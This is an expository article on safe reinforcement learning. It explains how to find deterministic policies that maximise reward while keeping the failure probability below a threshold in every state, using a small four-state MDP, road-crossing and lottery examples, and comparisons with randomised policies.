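# Deterministic policies that are optimal in every state under a chance constraint

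## What does it mean to be safe and best in every state?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent in some state picks an action and receives a reward, which may be negative. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Planning algorithms use known probabilities, whereas in reinforcement learning a program has to find good behaviour by trying actions and observing the results. For a self-driving car, the state might hold the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions might be braking or changing lane, and the reward might be minus one for every second of the journey.

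A policy that earns a high average reward can still crash, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add safety constraints. In one strict version of the problem, the goal is to find a single fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, earns as much reward as possible, and keeps the probability of failure below a limit from every state. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) set out this version in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and found no existing method that fully addressed it.

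### Two numbers for every state

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each state. A randomised policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. In their basic form, both kinds depend only on the current state. Outcomes are still random under a deterministic policy because the environment is random.

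Under any one policy, each state s has a value and a failure probability. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

An episode ends when it reaches a terminal state, and the designer marks certain terminal states as failures (a collision, for example). The failure probability P(s) is the probability that an episode starting in s eventually ends in a failure state. The designer also picks a threshold θ, the largest failure probability allowed. A state is safe under a policy if P(s) is at most θ, and unsafe otherwise.

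Whether a state is safe in this sense depends on the policy. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, illustrate this with a six-by-six grid that has failure cells along two edges and two goal cells. They set the threshold at 0.13. The policy with the lowest failure probabilities keeps every cell safe except the failure cells themselves. The policy with the highest value raises the average value only slightly, from 0.442 to 0.46, and makes two more cells unsafe.

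Without a safety limit, a finite MDP always has a deterministic policy that attains the highest possible value in every state. Lee and his co-authors want something similar with the limit in place. In each state, the agent should take the safe action with the highest value or, if no action is safe, the least unsafe one. They call this requirement uniform, meaning that a single policy must meet it in every state. In workshop slides of the same title, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) describe the goal as "safe and optimal" where possible and "least unsafe" elsewhere.

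The provision for hopeless states matters in practice because a car already sliding on ice, for example, may have no action that brings its failure probability under θ. An ordinary constrained optimisation problem then has no solution, but the policy must still choose an action.

Whether an action is safe depends on what the policy does afterwards, so actions cannot be sorted into safe and unsafe before the policy is optimised. A policy that suits one starting state also may not suit another.

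### Why one fixed rule, and why everywhere

The problem grew out of work on autonomous driving. In 2019 the three Waterloo researchers and two colleagues published WiseMove, a framework for studying safe deep reinforcement learning in self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues motivate their problem by saying that such a car should perform well while keeping the probability of a hazard bounded in every situation.

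They justify determinism with one word, explainability, presumably because an engineer investigating an incident can look up the state and find the one action the policy prescribes there. Geibel and Wysotzki had considered only deterministic policies, for efficiency and to make the agent's behaviour predictable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, adds that such policies are easy to implement and help several agents to coordinate, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. These arguments rest on engineering judgement and matter most where people have to anticipate or audit what the machine does. They do not show that a deterministic policy is safer in the sense of having a lower P.

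Requiring a guarantee in every state addresses a weakness of averages, which can hide poor results in rare states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common formulations, and in all of them the agent maximises a value averaged over a distribution of starting states. The most popular one averages the safety cost in the same way. Suppose a car has a failure probability of 0.1% in 99 out of 100 equally likely starting situations and 50% in the last, a mountain road in heavy rain. The average is about 0.6%, which meets a limit of 1% even though the car fails half the time on the mountain road. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, also criticise limits on expected risk for allowing dangerous behaviour in rare states,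 and they place constraints on all reachable states.

Geibel and Wysotzki object to replacing a separate limit on the probability of failure with a large negative reward for failing. A designer cannot tell from the size of the penalty how probable failure will be under the resulting policy. They also find it inappropriate to mix the return with the risk of failure. In a chemical plant, the return stands for the yield, and an explosion that kills people does not belong on the same scale.

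### Three ways to limit danger

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "constraint" for several different promises. Three of them are easy to confuse.

The most common safety constraint is a limit on expected cost. Each step has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below some number d. This constraint is popular because it is mathematically convenient. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the expected cost is linear in how often the policy uses each action in each state, so a linear program can solve the problem when the transition probabilities are known. The solution is in general a randomised policy.

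What the limit leaves open is how the cost spreads over episodes. Suppose that nine episodes in ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 100. The expected cost is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

and the policy meets a limit of 10 exactly. This is the worst that can happen at that size: by Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost with a mean of 10 reaches 100 in at most one episode in ten. But the same limit also permits a cost of 1,000 in one episode in a hundred, or 10,000 in one in a thousand. For a fuel bill, that may be acceptable. Where a single bad episode is the thing to prevent, it is the wrong promise.

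We can close this gap by requiring that the total cost of an episode stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. With a budget of 50 and δ = 0.05, the policy above violates this requirement because a tenth of its episodes exceed the budget. The requirement is one kind of chance constraint, which limits the probability of an unwanted event. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must not exceed its battery's charge before it reaches a charging station. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) covers the strictest case, in which an agent must stay below a fixed amount of damage with probability one.

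Under a chance constraint, the state alone no longer determines the risk. Two cars at the same junction, one with a nearly full battery and the other with 5% left, are in the same state on a map, but their chances of running out differ. No single risk estimate for the junction can be right for both unless the state also records the remaining charge. According to Lu and Yi, the problem is difficult because a budget constraint depends on the distribution of whole trajectories and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally nonconvex, so the linear structure of the expected-cost problem is lost.

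The Waterloo problem uses a limit on the probability of reaching failure, P(s) ≤ θ. This is also a chance constraint, but it is much easier to handle than a budget. Geibel and Wysotzki prove the reason in a few lines. Charge a cost of 1 when an episode ends in a failure state, and a cost of 0 for everything else. Failure states are terminal, so no episode can incur the cost twice, and the undiscounted total C is either 1 or 0. Its expectation is

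E[C] = 1 × P(s) + 0 × (1 − P(s)) = P(s)

The failure probability is therefore an expected cumulative cost. The complaint about expected costs does not apply here, because the total can only be 0 or 1, so a rare cost of 100 cannot occur.

It follows that P can be worked out one step at a time, just like value. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and π(s) for the action that the policy assigns to s. Then

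P(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × P(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, with P = 1 in failure states and P = 0 in all other terminal states. That gives one linear equation for each state, and the agent needs no memory of how it got there. Evaluating a policy this way is easy. Finding the best deterministic policy under the constraint is another matter.

The argument depends on failure ending the episode. Wachi and colleagues consider the case where an agent can enter unsafe states repeatedly, and there the expected number of visits is only an upper bound on the failure probability. Limiting the expected number is therefore cautious, but it can be much stricter than limiting the probability. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.05 and then always spends ten steps inside. Its failure probability is 0.05, but its expected number of visits is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A limit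 of 0.1 on the expected number would rule out this policy, even though it meets a limit of 0.1 on the probability.

This also clears up an apparent contradiction in recent work. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that a limit on the probability of collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise warns that the usual expected-cost formulation does not guarantee that the agent stays in the safe set throughout with high probability. Both papers let an episode run for a fixed number of steps, so a trajectory can leave the safe set and come back. The two kinds of limit become equivalent if the designer ends the episode at the first exit.

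### A world with two states

Lee and colleagues built a very small MDP to show what goes wrong when an algorithm pursues their goal naively. It has four states in a row:

X – s1 – s2 – G

X is the failure state, G is the goal, and both are terminal. In s1 the agent chooses between L (left, towards X) and R (right, towards G). It moves in the chosen direction with probability p and in the opposite direction with probability 1 − p. In s2 only R is available, and the probabilities are reversed, so the agent reaches G with probability 1 − p and returns to s1 with probability p. Every step from s1 or s2 gives a reward of −1, and the terminal states give no reward.

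Only s1 offers a choice of action, so there are two deterministic policies. "Always L" plays L in s1 and the forced R in s2, and "always R" plays R in both. We use p = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, as Lee et al. do.

Under "always L", the agent in s1 falls into X with probability 0.7 and moves to s2 with probability 0.3. From s2 it returns to s1 with probability 0.7. The failure probabilities therefore satisfy

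P(s1) = 0.7 + 0.3 × P(s2)
P(s2) = 0.7 × P(s1)

Substituting the lower line into the upper one gives P(s1) = 0.7 + 0.21 × P(s1), so P(s1) = 0.7 / 0.79 = 0.886, and P(s2) = 0.620. The values follow in the same way, with a cost of 1 per step and a discount on whatever comes next:

V(s1) = −1 + 0.95 × 0.3 × V(s2)
V(s2) = −1 + 0.95 × 0.7 × V(s1)

These give V(s1) = −1.285 / 0.8105 = −1.585 and V(s2) = −2.054.

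Under "always R", the probabilities in s1 swap places:

P(s1) = 0.3 + 0.7 × P(s2)
P(s2) = 0.7 × P(s1)

Now P(s1) = 0.3 / 0.51 = 0.588 and P(s2) = 0.412. Each state leads to the other with probability 0.7 and ends the episode with probability 0.3, so both have the value V = −1 / (1 − 0.665) = −2.985. In the journal paper that followed, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023) derive general formulas from the same equations.

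| Policy | P(s1) | P(s2) | V(s1) | V(s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.886 | 0.620 | −1.585 | −2.054 |
| Always R | 0.588 | 0.412 | −2.985 | −2.985 |

"Always L" earns more in both states because each step reduces the reward and falling into X adds no further penalty, so crashing is the quickest way to stop the losses. Starting from s1, an episode lasts about 1.6 steps on average under "always L" and 3.3 under "always R". The reward in this example gives no reason to avoid X, so safety depends entirely on the constraint.

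The correct action in s1 depends on the threshold θ. If θ is 0.9, both policies are safe in both states and L is the better action. If θ is 0.85, the value in Lee et al., "always L" is unsafe in s1, so R is correct. At this threshold, "always L" would still be allowed and would earn more if only episodes starting in s2 counted. If θ is 0.5, neither action is safe in s1, but R is less unsafe.

The 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues also turns the goal into formal requirements. The central one is Pareto optimality in every state, meaning that no other policy can improve either value or failure probability without worsening the other. In a safe state, no policy that is at least as safe can earn more, and in an unsafe state, any policy that earns at least as much must be at least as likely to fail. Both policies in the example meet this requirement at any threshold, since "always L" earns more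 and "always R" is less likely to fail.

A further requirement therefore deals with unsafe states. In each unsafe state, the chosen policy must have the lowest failure probability among all policies that agree with it in its safe states. At θ = 0.85 this rules out "always L", because switching to R in s1, its only unsafe non-terminal state, would cut the failure probability there from 0.886 to 0.588. "Always R" passes because s1 and s2 are both safe under it.

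These two requirements are looser than the goal stated in words. At θ = 0.9, both policies meet the requirements, but only "always L" meets the goal.

### Why the failure probability takes no discount

The discount applies to value but not to the failure probability. Lee and colleagues insist that the failure probability stay undiscounted, even though discounting both would be convenient because many standard methods expect a discounted cost. They give an example of what happens when both are discounted.

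Let D be the failure probability with a discount of 0.95 for every step up to and including the one that fails. This matches the definition of discounted risk in Geibel and Wysotzki, who charge the cost as the agent leaves the failure state, one step after it enters. Under "always L",

D(s1) = 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × D(s2))
D(s2) = 0.95 × 0.7 × D(s1)

so D(s1) = 0.665 / 0.8105, or about 0.82. The true probability is 0.886. Against a threshold of 0.85, the discounted figure passes "always L" as safe in s1 when it is not.

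The size of the error depends on how discounting is applied. If the designer leaves the failing step undiscounted, the discounted risk is 0.864, so the policy correctly fails a threshold of 0.85 but would wrongly pass one of 0.87. Discounting never increases a sum of non-negative costs, so discounted risk cannot exceed true risk, and the only mistake it can cause is accepting an unsafe policy.

The error grows with the time to failure. Under "always R", whose episodes last longer, discounting lowers the failure probability in s1 from 0.588 to 0.511, a larger relative reduction than under "always L". A policy that is certain to crash at step 100 has a discounted failure probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, so it would satisfy a limit of 1%.

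We can also read the discounted number as the failure probability of an agent that has a 5% chance of vanishing harmlessly at each step. Such an agent lasts 20 steps on average, so it usually vanishes before a slow danger can make it fail. This makes the discounted number the wrong measure for a machine that stays in service.

Geibel and Wysotzki nevertheless suggested learning with the discounted risk while checking the threshold against the true risk. Their algorithm learns from a weighted combination of value and risk. When both have the same discount, the combination behaves like an ordinary reward and the learning converges. When only value is discounted, they warned, the learning may oscillate. On their grid, the suggested method produced the same policy as learning with the true risk.

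## Why is no single policy best from every starting state?

We usually state a constrained problem by choosing one starting state s and maximising V(s) over all policies with P(s) ≤ θ. We call this the per-state problem because the limit applies only at s. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, the best policy depends on which starting state we choose.

From s2, "always L" fails with probability 0.620 and "always R" with probability 0.412. Both are within the limit, so "always L" is better because its value is higher (−2.054 against −2.985). From s1, "always L" fails with probability 0.886, which is over the limit, so only "always R" remains, with a value of −2.985. The better policy from s2 therefore takes L in s1, but the only allowed policy from s1 takes R there, and a deterministic policy can take only one action in each state. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* uses this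 calculation to prove that a policy can solve the per-state problem for one state and not for another.

The conflict does not depend on the exact choice of 0.85. Comparing each threshold with the four failure probabilities gives the following answers:

| Threshold θ | Best policy from s1 | Best policy from s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.412 | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| 0.412 to 0.588 | None within the limit | Always R |
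| 0.588 to 0.620 | Always R | Always R |
| 0.620 to 0.886 | Always R | Always L |
| 0.886 and above | Always L | Always L |

No policy is best from both states when the limit θ is between 0.620 and 0.886, because 30% of episodes from s2 go straight to the goal and so P(s2) = 0.7 × P(s1). Even an agent certain to fail from s1 would fail from s2 with probability 0.7, so a limit of 0.85 at s2 doesn't restrict what the agent does in s1. More generally, P(s) is a weighted average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, so it can stay under θ even when one of those probabilities is far above θ.

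### Why Bellman's principle fails

Planning without constraints rests on Bellman's principle of optimality. If r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, the best achievable values satisfy

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

The best value of each state is computed from the best values of its successors, which do not depend on how the agent reached them. An algorithm can therefore choose the action for each state separately. As Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) explain in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, a policy that is optimal from the initial state is then also optimal from every state the agent can reach by following it.

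A limit on failure ties the choices together. The two-state example cannot show this, because it contains only one choice, so consider a delivery robot that has to cross road u and then road m, with a 5% limit on the probability of being hit. Hurrying takes one minute at either road and carries a 4% risk. Waiting for a gap carries no risk, but takes ten minutes at u and two at m. If the robot hurries at both roads, its failure probability from u is

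0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.078

which is too high, so it can hurry at only one of them. Count each minute as a reward of −1, with a discount of 0.95 between the crossings. From u, hurrying at u costs 1 + 0.95 × 0.96 × 2 = 2.82, and hurrying at m costs 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 10.95. The robot should hurry at u and wait at m. But a robot that starts at m should hurry there, at a cost of 1 instead of 2.

Both plans keep the failure probability at or below 5% from either road, but neither is best from both. Imposing the limit in every state therefore does not by itself restore a single best policy.

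El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) face the same obstacle with a different kind of constraint in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*. They cap the probability that an agent is in a given state at a given time, for example to keep rescue vehicles out of certain parts of a disaster area. That probability depends on the product of the transition matrices for all earlier steps, and each decision changes one of those matrices. Backward induction, which starts from the last step and picks the best action state by state, relies on those decisions being independent, so it may return a policy that violates the caps.

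The problem arises when we compare the failure probability with a fixed threshold. Calculating that probability is not the cause, since it obeys a one-step equation, as value does. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, note that a constrained problem can still give conflicting answers at different times when both its objective and its risk measure are consistent over time.

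### Two older examples

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, gave an example in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle. Chong and his co-authors reproduce it with the same numbers. A process starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters a first group of states, where it stays forever and earns nothing. Otherwise it goes to state y, the only state with a choice of action. Action a leads to a second group, which pays $10 per step, and action b to a third, which pays $20. Each group contains some bad states, and the expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 0.125. That share is 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the third.

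For an agent starting in x, choosing b would give

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

so b is forbidden and the agent must plan to take a. For an agent starting in y, b gives 0.1, which is within the limit, and pays twice as much. Haviv found this unreasonable. What forbids b is the time the process might have spent in the first group, and an agent that has arrived in y can no longer go there.

*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) describes a delivery company with a limited budget. Its truck can be new, worn or broken. The company can deliver furniture, which hardly damages the truck, or appliances, which pay more but wear it out. It can also service a worn truck or repair a broken one. All these actions require the truck, which costs 2 units. Delivering appliances also requires a forklift, which costs 3, and repairs require a mechanic, who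 costs 4. Together the three cost 9, which exceeds the budget of 8.

If the truck is new, the company should buy the truck and the forklift, deliver appliances, and service the truck after the first year. The truck then never breaks, so the company doesn't need a mechanic. If the truck is already broken, the company needs the mechanic, cannot afford the forklift, and should deliver furniture once the truck runs again. Each plan is the only best one for its own starting state, so no single plan is best from both.

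Two further results in the same paper help to locate the cause. Dolgov and Durfee prove that, for any given starting state, some deterministic policy is as good as any policy that randomises or remembers the past, so the ban on randomising cannot be what prevents a single best policy here. They also show that recording in the state which resources the company holds restores Bellman's principle, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources.

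### What to ask for instead

Because no single policy is best from every state, Lee and colleagues look for a policy with several weaker properties. The table gives these properties in words and symbols. V and P belong to the chosen policy π, and V′ and P′ to any rival policy π′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. A subscript θ marks the policy chosen at threshold θ.

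| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality, safe states | No rival that is at least as safe earns more | P′(s) ≤ P(s) ⇒ V′(s) ≤ V(s) |
| Pareto optimality, unsafe states | Any rival that earns at least as much is at least as likely to fail | V′(s) ≥ V(s) ⇒ P′(s) ≥ P(s) |
| Least unsafe | No rival with the same actions in the safe states is less likely to fail from an unsafe state | π′ = π in all safe states ⇒ P′(s) ≥ P(s) in all unsafe states |
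| Best value | In a safe state, no permitted action earns more | Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every permitted a |
| Tie-breaking, safe states | Among policies of equal value, none is less likely to fail | V′(s) = V(s) ⇒ P′(s) ≥ P(s) |
| Tie-breaking, unsafe states | Among policies with equal failure probability, none earns more | P′(s) = P(s) ⇒ V′(s) ≤ V(s) |
| Monotonicity | A looser limit never lowers the value in states that are safe under it, and never lowers the failure probability anywhere | If θ₁ ≤ θ₂, then V_θ₁(s) ≤ V_θ₂(s) in states safe at θ₂, and P_θ₁(s) ≤ P_θ₂(s) in all states |

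Pareto optimality still allows trade-offs between reward and safety. Lee and colleagues want safety to come first in unsafe states, so their "least unsafe" condition rules out trade-offs there. In each unsafe state, the policy must pick the action with the lowest failure probability, given what it does afterwards.

Suppose two routes take equally long and carry risks of 1% and 2%, under a limit of 5%. Without the tie-breaking rules, the safe-state rule in the first row of the table would accept the riskier route, because the safer one does not earn more. The journal paper proves that with the tie-breaking rules added, the policy is Pareto optimal in the full sense in every state.

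An engineer would want to check monotonicity. If raising the limit from 1% to 2% made the car take longer, they would be right to suspect the algorithm.

Pareto optimality is also a goal in its own right in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026) point out in *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that adding several rewards into one score often misses some of the best trade-offs. They propose a Bellman operator (an update based on one-step lookahead) that takes a preference between the objectives as an input.

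Pareto optimality already rules out the plan that hurries at m, because that plan is not Pareto optimal at u. From u, it has the same 4% failure probability as the plan that hurries at u, but it costs 10.95 instead of 2.82. The plan that hurries at u is Pareto optimal at both roads, because no plan that is as safe from m costs less from m.

### The requirements applied to the two-state example

Both policies in the example meet the Pareto optimality requirement at every threshold. At θ = 0.85, "always R" also meets the "least unsafe" requirement at s1, but "always L" does not.

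The two policies differ in both value and failure probability in s1 and in s2, so "always R" also meets the tie-breaking rules. Monotonicity holds if the designer uses "always R" below 0.886 and "always L" at or above it, because value and failure probability both rise at the switch.

"Best value" depends on which actions are permitted. Suppose an action is permitted only if taking it once and then following the policy is no more likely to lead to failure than following the policy from the start. Under "always R", taking L once from s1 gives a failure probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.412 = 0.824. This is higher than the policy's own 0.588, so L is not permitted and "always R" counts as having the best value.

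"Always R" is therefore the answer at θ = 0.85. Under this policy, an agent that starts in s2 gets −2.985, although it could get −2.054 with a failure probability of 0.620, well under the limit. Its discounted cost is about 45% higher, and its episodes last 3.3 steps on average instead of 2.2. Its failure probability falls from 0.620 to 0.412, but the constraint did not require this reduction at s2.

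### Should the limit follow the agent?

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether an agent should still have to meet the full limit in a state it reaches later.

Suppose that every mission begins in s2. Out of 1,000 missions under "always L", about 620 fail, which is fewer than the 850 the designer was willing to accept. An agent that reaches s1 has a failure probability above 0.85, but the designer allowed for that possibility when setting the limit for s2. On this view, the stricter rule gives up reward to enforce a limit in s1 that the designer never set.

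Chong and his co-authors formalize this view. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the optimal policy from x remains optimal in a later state if we adjust the limit there for what might have happened elsewhere. Bellman's principle therefore holds for the adjusted problem. In Haviv's example, the first group contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the total. That leaves 0.025 for the half of the runs that pass through y, or 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05 within those runs. Action b has a risk of 0.1, which exceeds this limit, so a is the right choice in y after all.

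*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) likewise defines consistency relative to a stated family of later problems. "Always L" is inconsistent if we test it in s1 against 0.85, but consistent if we test it against what the limit at s2 leaves over. That is 0.85 / 0.7 = 1.21, which is above 1 and so imposes no restriction.

That last figure shows the problem with adjusted limits. Chong and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a lottery. Chow and Pavone give a version with simple numbers, in which a player wins with probability 0.1, then decides whether to squander or save, and must keep the probability of going bankrupt to at most 0.3.

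| Outcome and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

Before the draw, the best permitted plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and its expected satisfaction is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The plan stays within the limit of 0.3, even though a winner is certain to go bankrupt, because the probability of winning is only 0.1. If the same limit applies again after the draw, a winner has to save.

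Chow and Pavone's remedy gives the agent a new risk allowance after each event, and the average of the possible new allowances must not exceed the old one. The resulting plan never contradicts itself. Chow and Pavone report that the agent saves in both cases under their method, for a satisfaction of 12, but this is a mistake in the worked example. Allowances of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss average 0.28, so they also satisfy the equation, and they give a satisfaction of 14. In the correct solution, therefore, the winner squanders. The policy also depends on both the state and the remaining allowance, so it does not assign one action to each state.

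By the same arithmetic, the car on the mountain road could fail half the time and still meet an average limit of 1%. This is why Zhou and colleagues constrain every reachable state. A car also has no natural starting state, because its owner may switch on the autopilot anywhere, including halfway down a mountain.

Judging risk only from the start can also lead to strange behaviour, as Chow and Pavone show with a limit on the variance of total cost. In their example, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second normally costs 10. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the planner chooses a policy that incurs a cost of 20 in the second step whenever the first cost 0, so every run costs 20 and the variance is zero.

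Applying the limit in every state resolves the lottery case but not Haviv's. The limit still applies at x, where choosing b in y makes the figure 0.15. Adding limits can only remove options, so if b was forbidden when the limit applied only at x, it remains forbidden when the limit also applies at y.

Haviv proposed requiring each run to meet the limit with probability one. His example then has no solution, as he acknowledged, because half of all runs enter the first group and spend 20% of their time in bad states. The rule is even stricter when a failure ends the episode. An episode either fails or does not, so the rule requires a failure probability of zero. No policy can achieve that from s1 in the two-state example, because each action there leads directly to X with a probability of at least 0.3.

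Chong and his co-authors draw the more useful lesson that a constraint should cover only what a decision can still affect. When they drop the limit on the first group in Haviv's example, b becomes the best action from both x and y. The failure probability P(s) partly fits this principle, because it counts only what can happen after s. "Least unsafe" fits it a little better, because it allows for states that no policy can make safe.

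Applying the limit in every state seems right to us, despite its drawbacks, for a machine that people may switch on anywhere or whose rare situations matter as much as its common ones. For a rocket that always leaves from the same pad, a limit at the start may be enough. The designer doesn't have to use the same number everywhere in either case, although the Waterloo problem does.

### Does such a policy always exist?

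In their workshop paper, Lee and colleagues assume that a policy with the desired properties exists. They do not prove it in the journal paper either, where they claim only that their stable operator "partially respects" the requirements. Whether such a policy exists depends on which actions count as permitted under "best value".

With the narrow definition used above, a suitable policy always exists, but it may earn less than another safe policy would. In every state, it takes an action that minimises the failure probability and, if several do, the one among them with the highest value. Minimising failure alone is an ordinary unconstrained problem, so in a finite MDP whose episodes always end, one deterministic policy does this in all states. No other policy is safer from any state, and none that is equally safe from a state earns more there. The policy therefore satisfies Pareto optimality,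 "least unsafe" and the tie-breaking rules. It also satisfies "best value", because the only permitted actions are equally safe ones, and monotonicity, because it is the same at every threshold. However, it ignores θ, so in the two-state example it plays "always R" even at θ = 0.9, where "always L" would be safe and earn more.

A wider definition would permit any action that keeps the failure probability within θ when the agent takes it once and then follows the policy. The policy would then have to use the risk that θ allows. But under this definition, the two-state example has no solution at θ = 0.85. "Always L" still fails "least unsafe". "Always R" now fails "best value", because taking L once and then following "always R" has a failure probability of 0.824, which is within the limit, and raises the value from −2.985 to −1.851. Lee and colleagues attribute the oscillation of simple learning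 methods to this mismatch.

Under the narrow definition, a policy can meet all the requirements and still use some of the allowed risk to lower its cost. With a 5% limit, the robot that hurries at u and waits at m meets them all, and its discounted cost from u is 2.82, compared with 11.9 for the safest plan, which waits at both roads.

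## What does randomising gain, and what does it cost?

The robot that hurries at u and waits at m has a failure probability of 4% under a limit of 5%, and a biased coin lets it use the remaining percentage point. If it always hurries at u and hurries at m with probability 0.26, its failure probability from u is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.26 × 0.04 = 0.05

and its discounted cost from u falls from 2.82 to 2.59. Without the coin, the robot pays about 9% more. We call this difference the price of determinism. In the two-state example it is much larger.

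### Choosing how often to act

The classical method for constrained MDPs applies when the designer knows the transition probabilities. It chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the policy follows from those frequencies. Write μ(s, a) for the expected number of times in an episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. The agent acts in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, so for every non-terminal state s′

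Σ μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × μ(s, a)

where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left-hand sum runs over the actions in s′, and the right-hand sum over all states and actions. With discounting, a visit at step t counts only γᵗ, and a factor γ goes in front of the right-hand sum.

The expected total reward is Σ r(s, a) × μ(s, a), and the expected total cost has the same form. The objective and constraints are all linear in μ, so finding the best occupancy measure is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

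For the two-state example, let episodes start in s1 and leave out the discount for the moment. Let x and y be the expected number of times the agent plays L and R in s1, and z the expected number of visits to s2. At θ = 0.85 the programme is

minimise x + y + z
subject to x + y = 1 + 0.7z
z = 0.3x + 0.7y
0.7x + 0.3y ≤ 0.85

The two equations set the average number of actions in each state equal to the average number of arrivals there, and the last line adds up the chances of falling from s1 into X. The solution is x = 1.1125, y = 0.2375 and z = 0.5. On average, the agent acts x + y = 1.35 times in s1, so it should play L there with probability 1.1125 / 1.35 = 0.824. Episodes then last 1.85 steps on average, compared with 3.33 under "always R".

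Randomisation appears because a linear programme like this, if it has an optimum, has one at a corner of the set of allowed points. Without the safety limit, the corners are the deterministic policies. The limit cuts through that set and makes a new corner on the edge between "always L" and "always R", which is a policy that randomises between L and R.

At a corner, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of equations and limits, which here is three. Each state the agent visits needs at least one action, so one variable is left over, and it can give one state a second action to randomise over. With K limits, the policy needs to randomise in at most K states (or one state may mix several actions). An agent with a million states and one limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one of them. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 2021; first published in 1999) is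 a textbook that covers both the programme and the number of randomisations.

The bound applies to limits measured from a single starting distribution. The Waterloo problem has a separate limit for each state, and with that many limits the bound no longer rules anything out.

### Coins and discounts

We now restore the discount of 0.95 on the reward and leave the failure probability undiscounted. If the agent plays L with probability 0.824 at every visit, it moves from s1 to s2 with probability 0.824 × 0.3 + 0.176 × 0.7 = 0.370, so

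V(s1) = −1 + 0.95 × 0.370 × V(s2)
V(s2) = −1 + 0.95 × 0.7 × V(s1)

These give V(s1) = −1.765 and V(s2) = −2.17. From s1, the best deterministic policy within the limit gets −2.985, a loss 69% larger.

From s2, however, "always L" is within the limit and still better, at −2.054, so the coin narrows the gap between the two starting states but doesn't close it. Randomising doesn't produce a policy that is best from every state in the robot example either. The coin at m is best for a start at u, but for a start at m, hurrying for certain is better, with a cost of 1 instead of 1.74.

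The agent can also toss its coin once, at the start of the episode, and then follow one deterministic policy to the end. Drawing "always L" with probability q gives a failure probability from s1 of

q × 0.886 + (1 − q) × 0.588

which reaches 0.85 at q = 0.879. The value is then about −1.755, slightly better than −1.765. Agents that drew "always R" return to s1 more often than those that drew "always L", so the share playing L falls from 88% at the first visit to 76% at the second. The risky action therefore comes earlier on average. That helps because a step saved late in the episode is worth less after discounting, while a late failure counts as much as an early one.

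The agent should therefore take its risks as early as possible. The best policy overall plays L on the first visit to s1, chooses between L and R with nearly equal probability on the second, and plays R from then on.

| Rule for an agent starting in s1 | Failure probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always R | 0.588 | −2.985 |
| L with probability 0.824 at every visit | 0.850 | −1.765 |
| One draw at the start, "always L" with probability 0.879 | 0.850 | −1.755 |
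| L first, then L with probability 0.536, then R | 0.850 | −1.736 |

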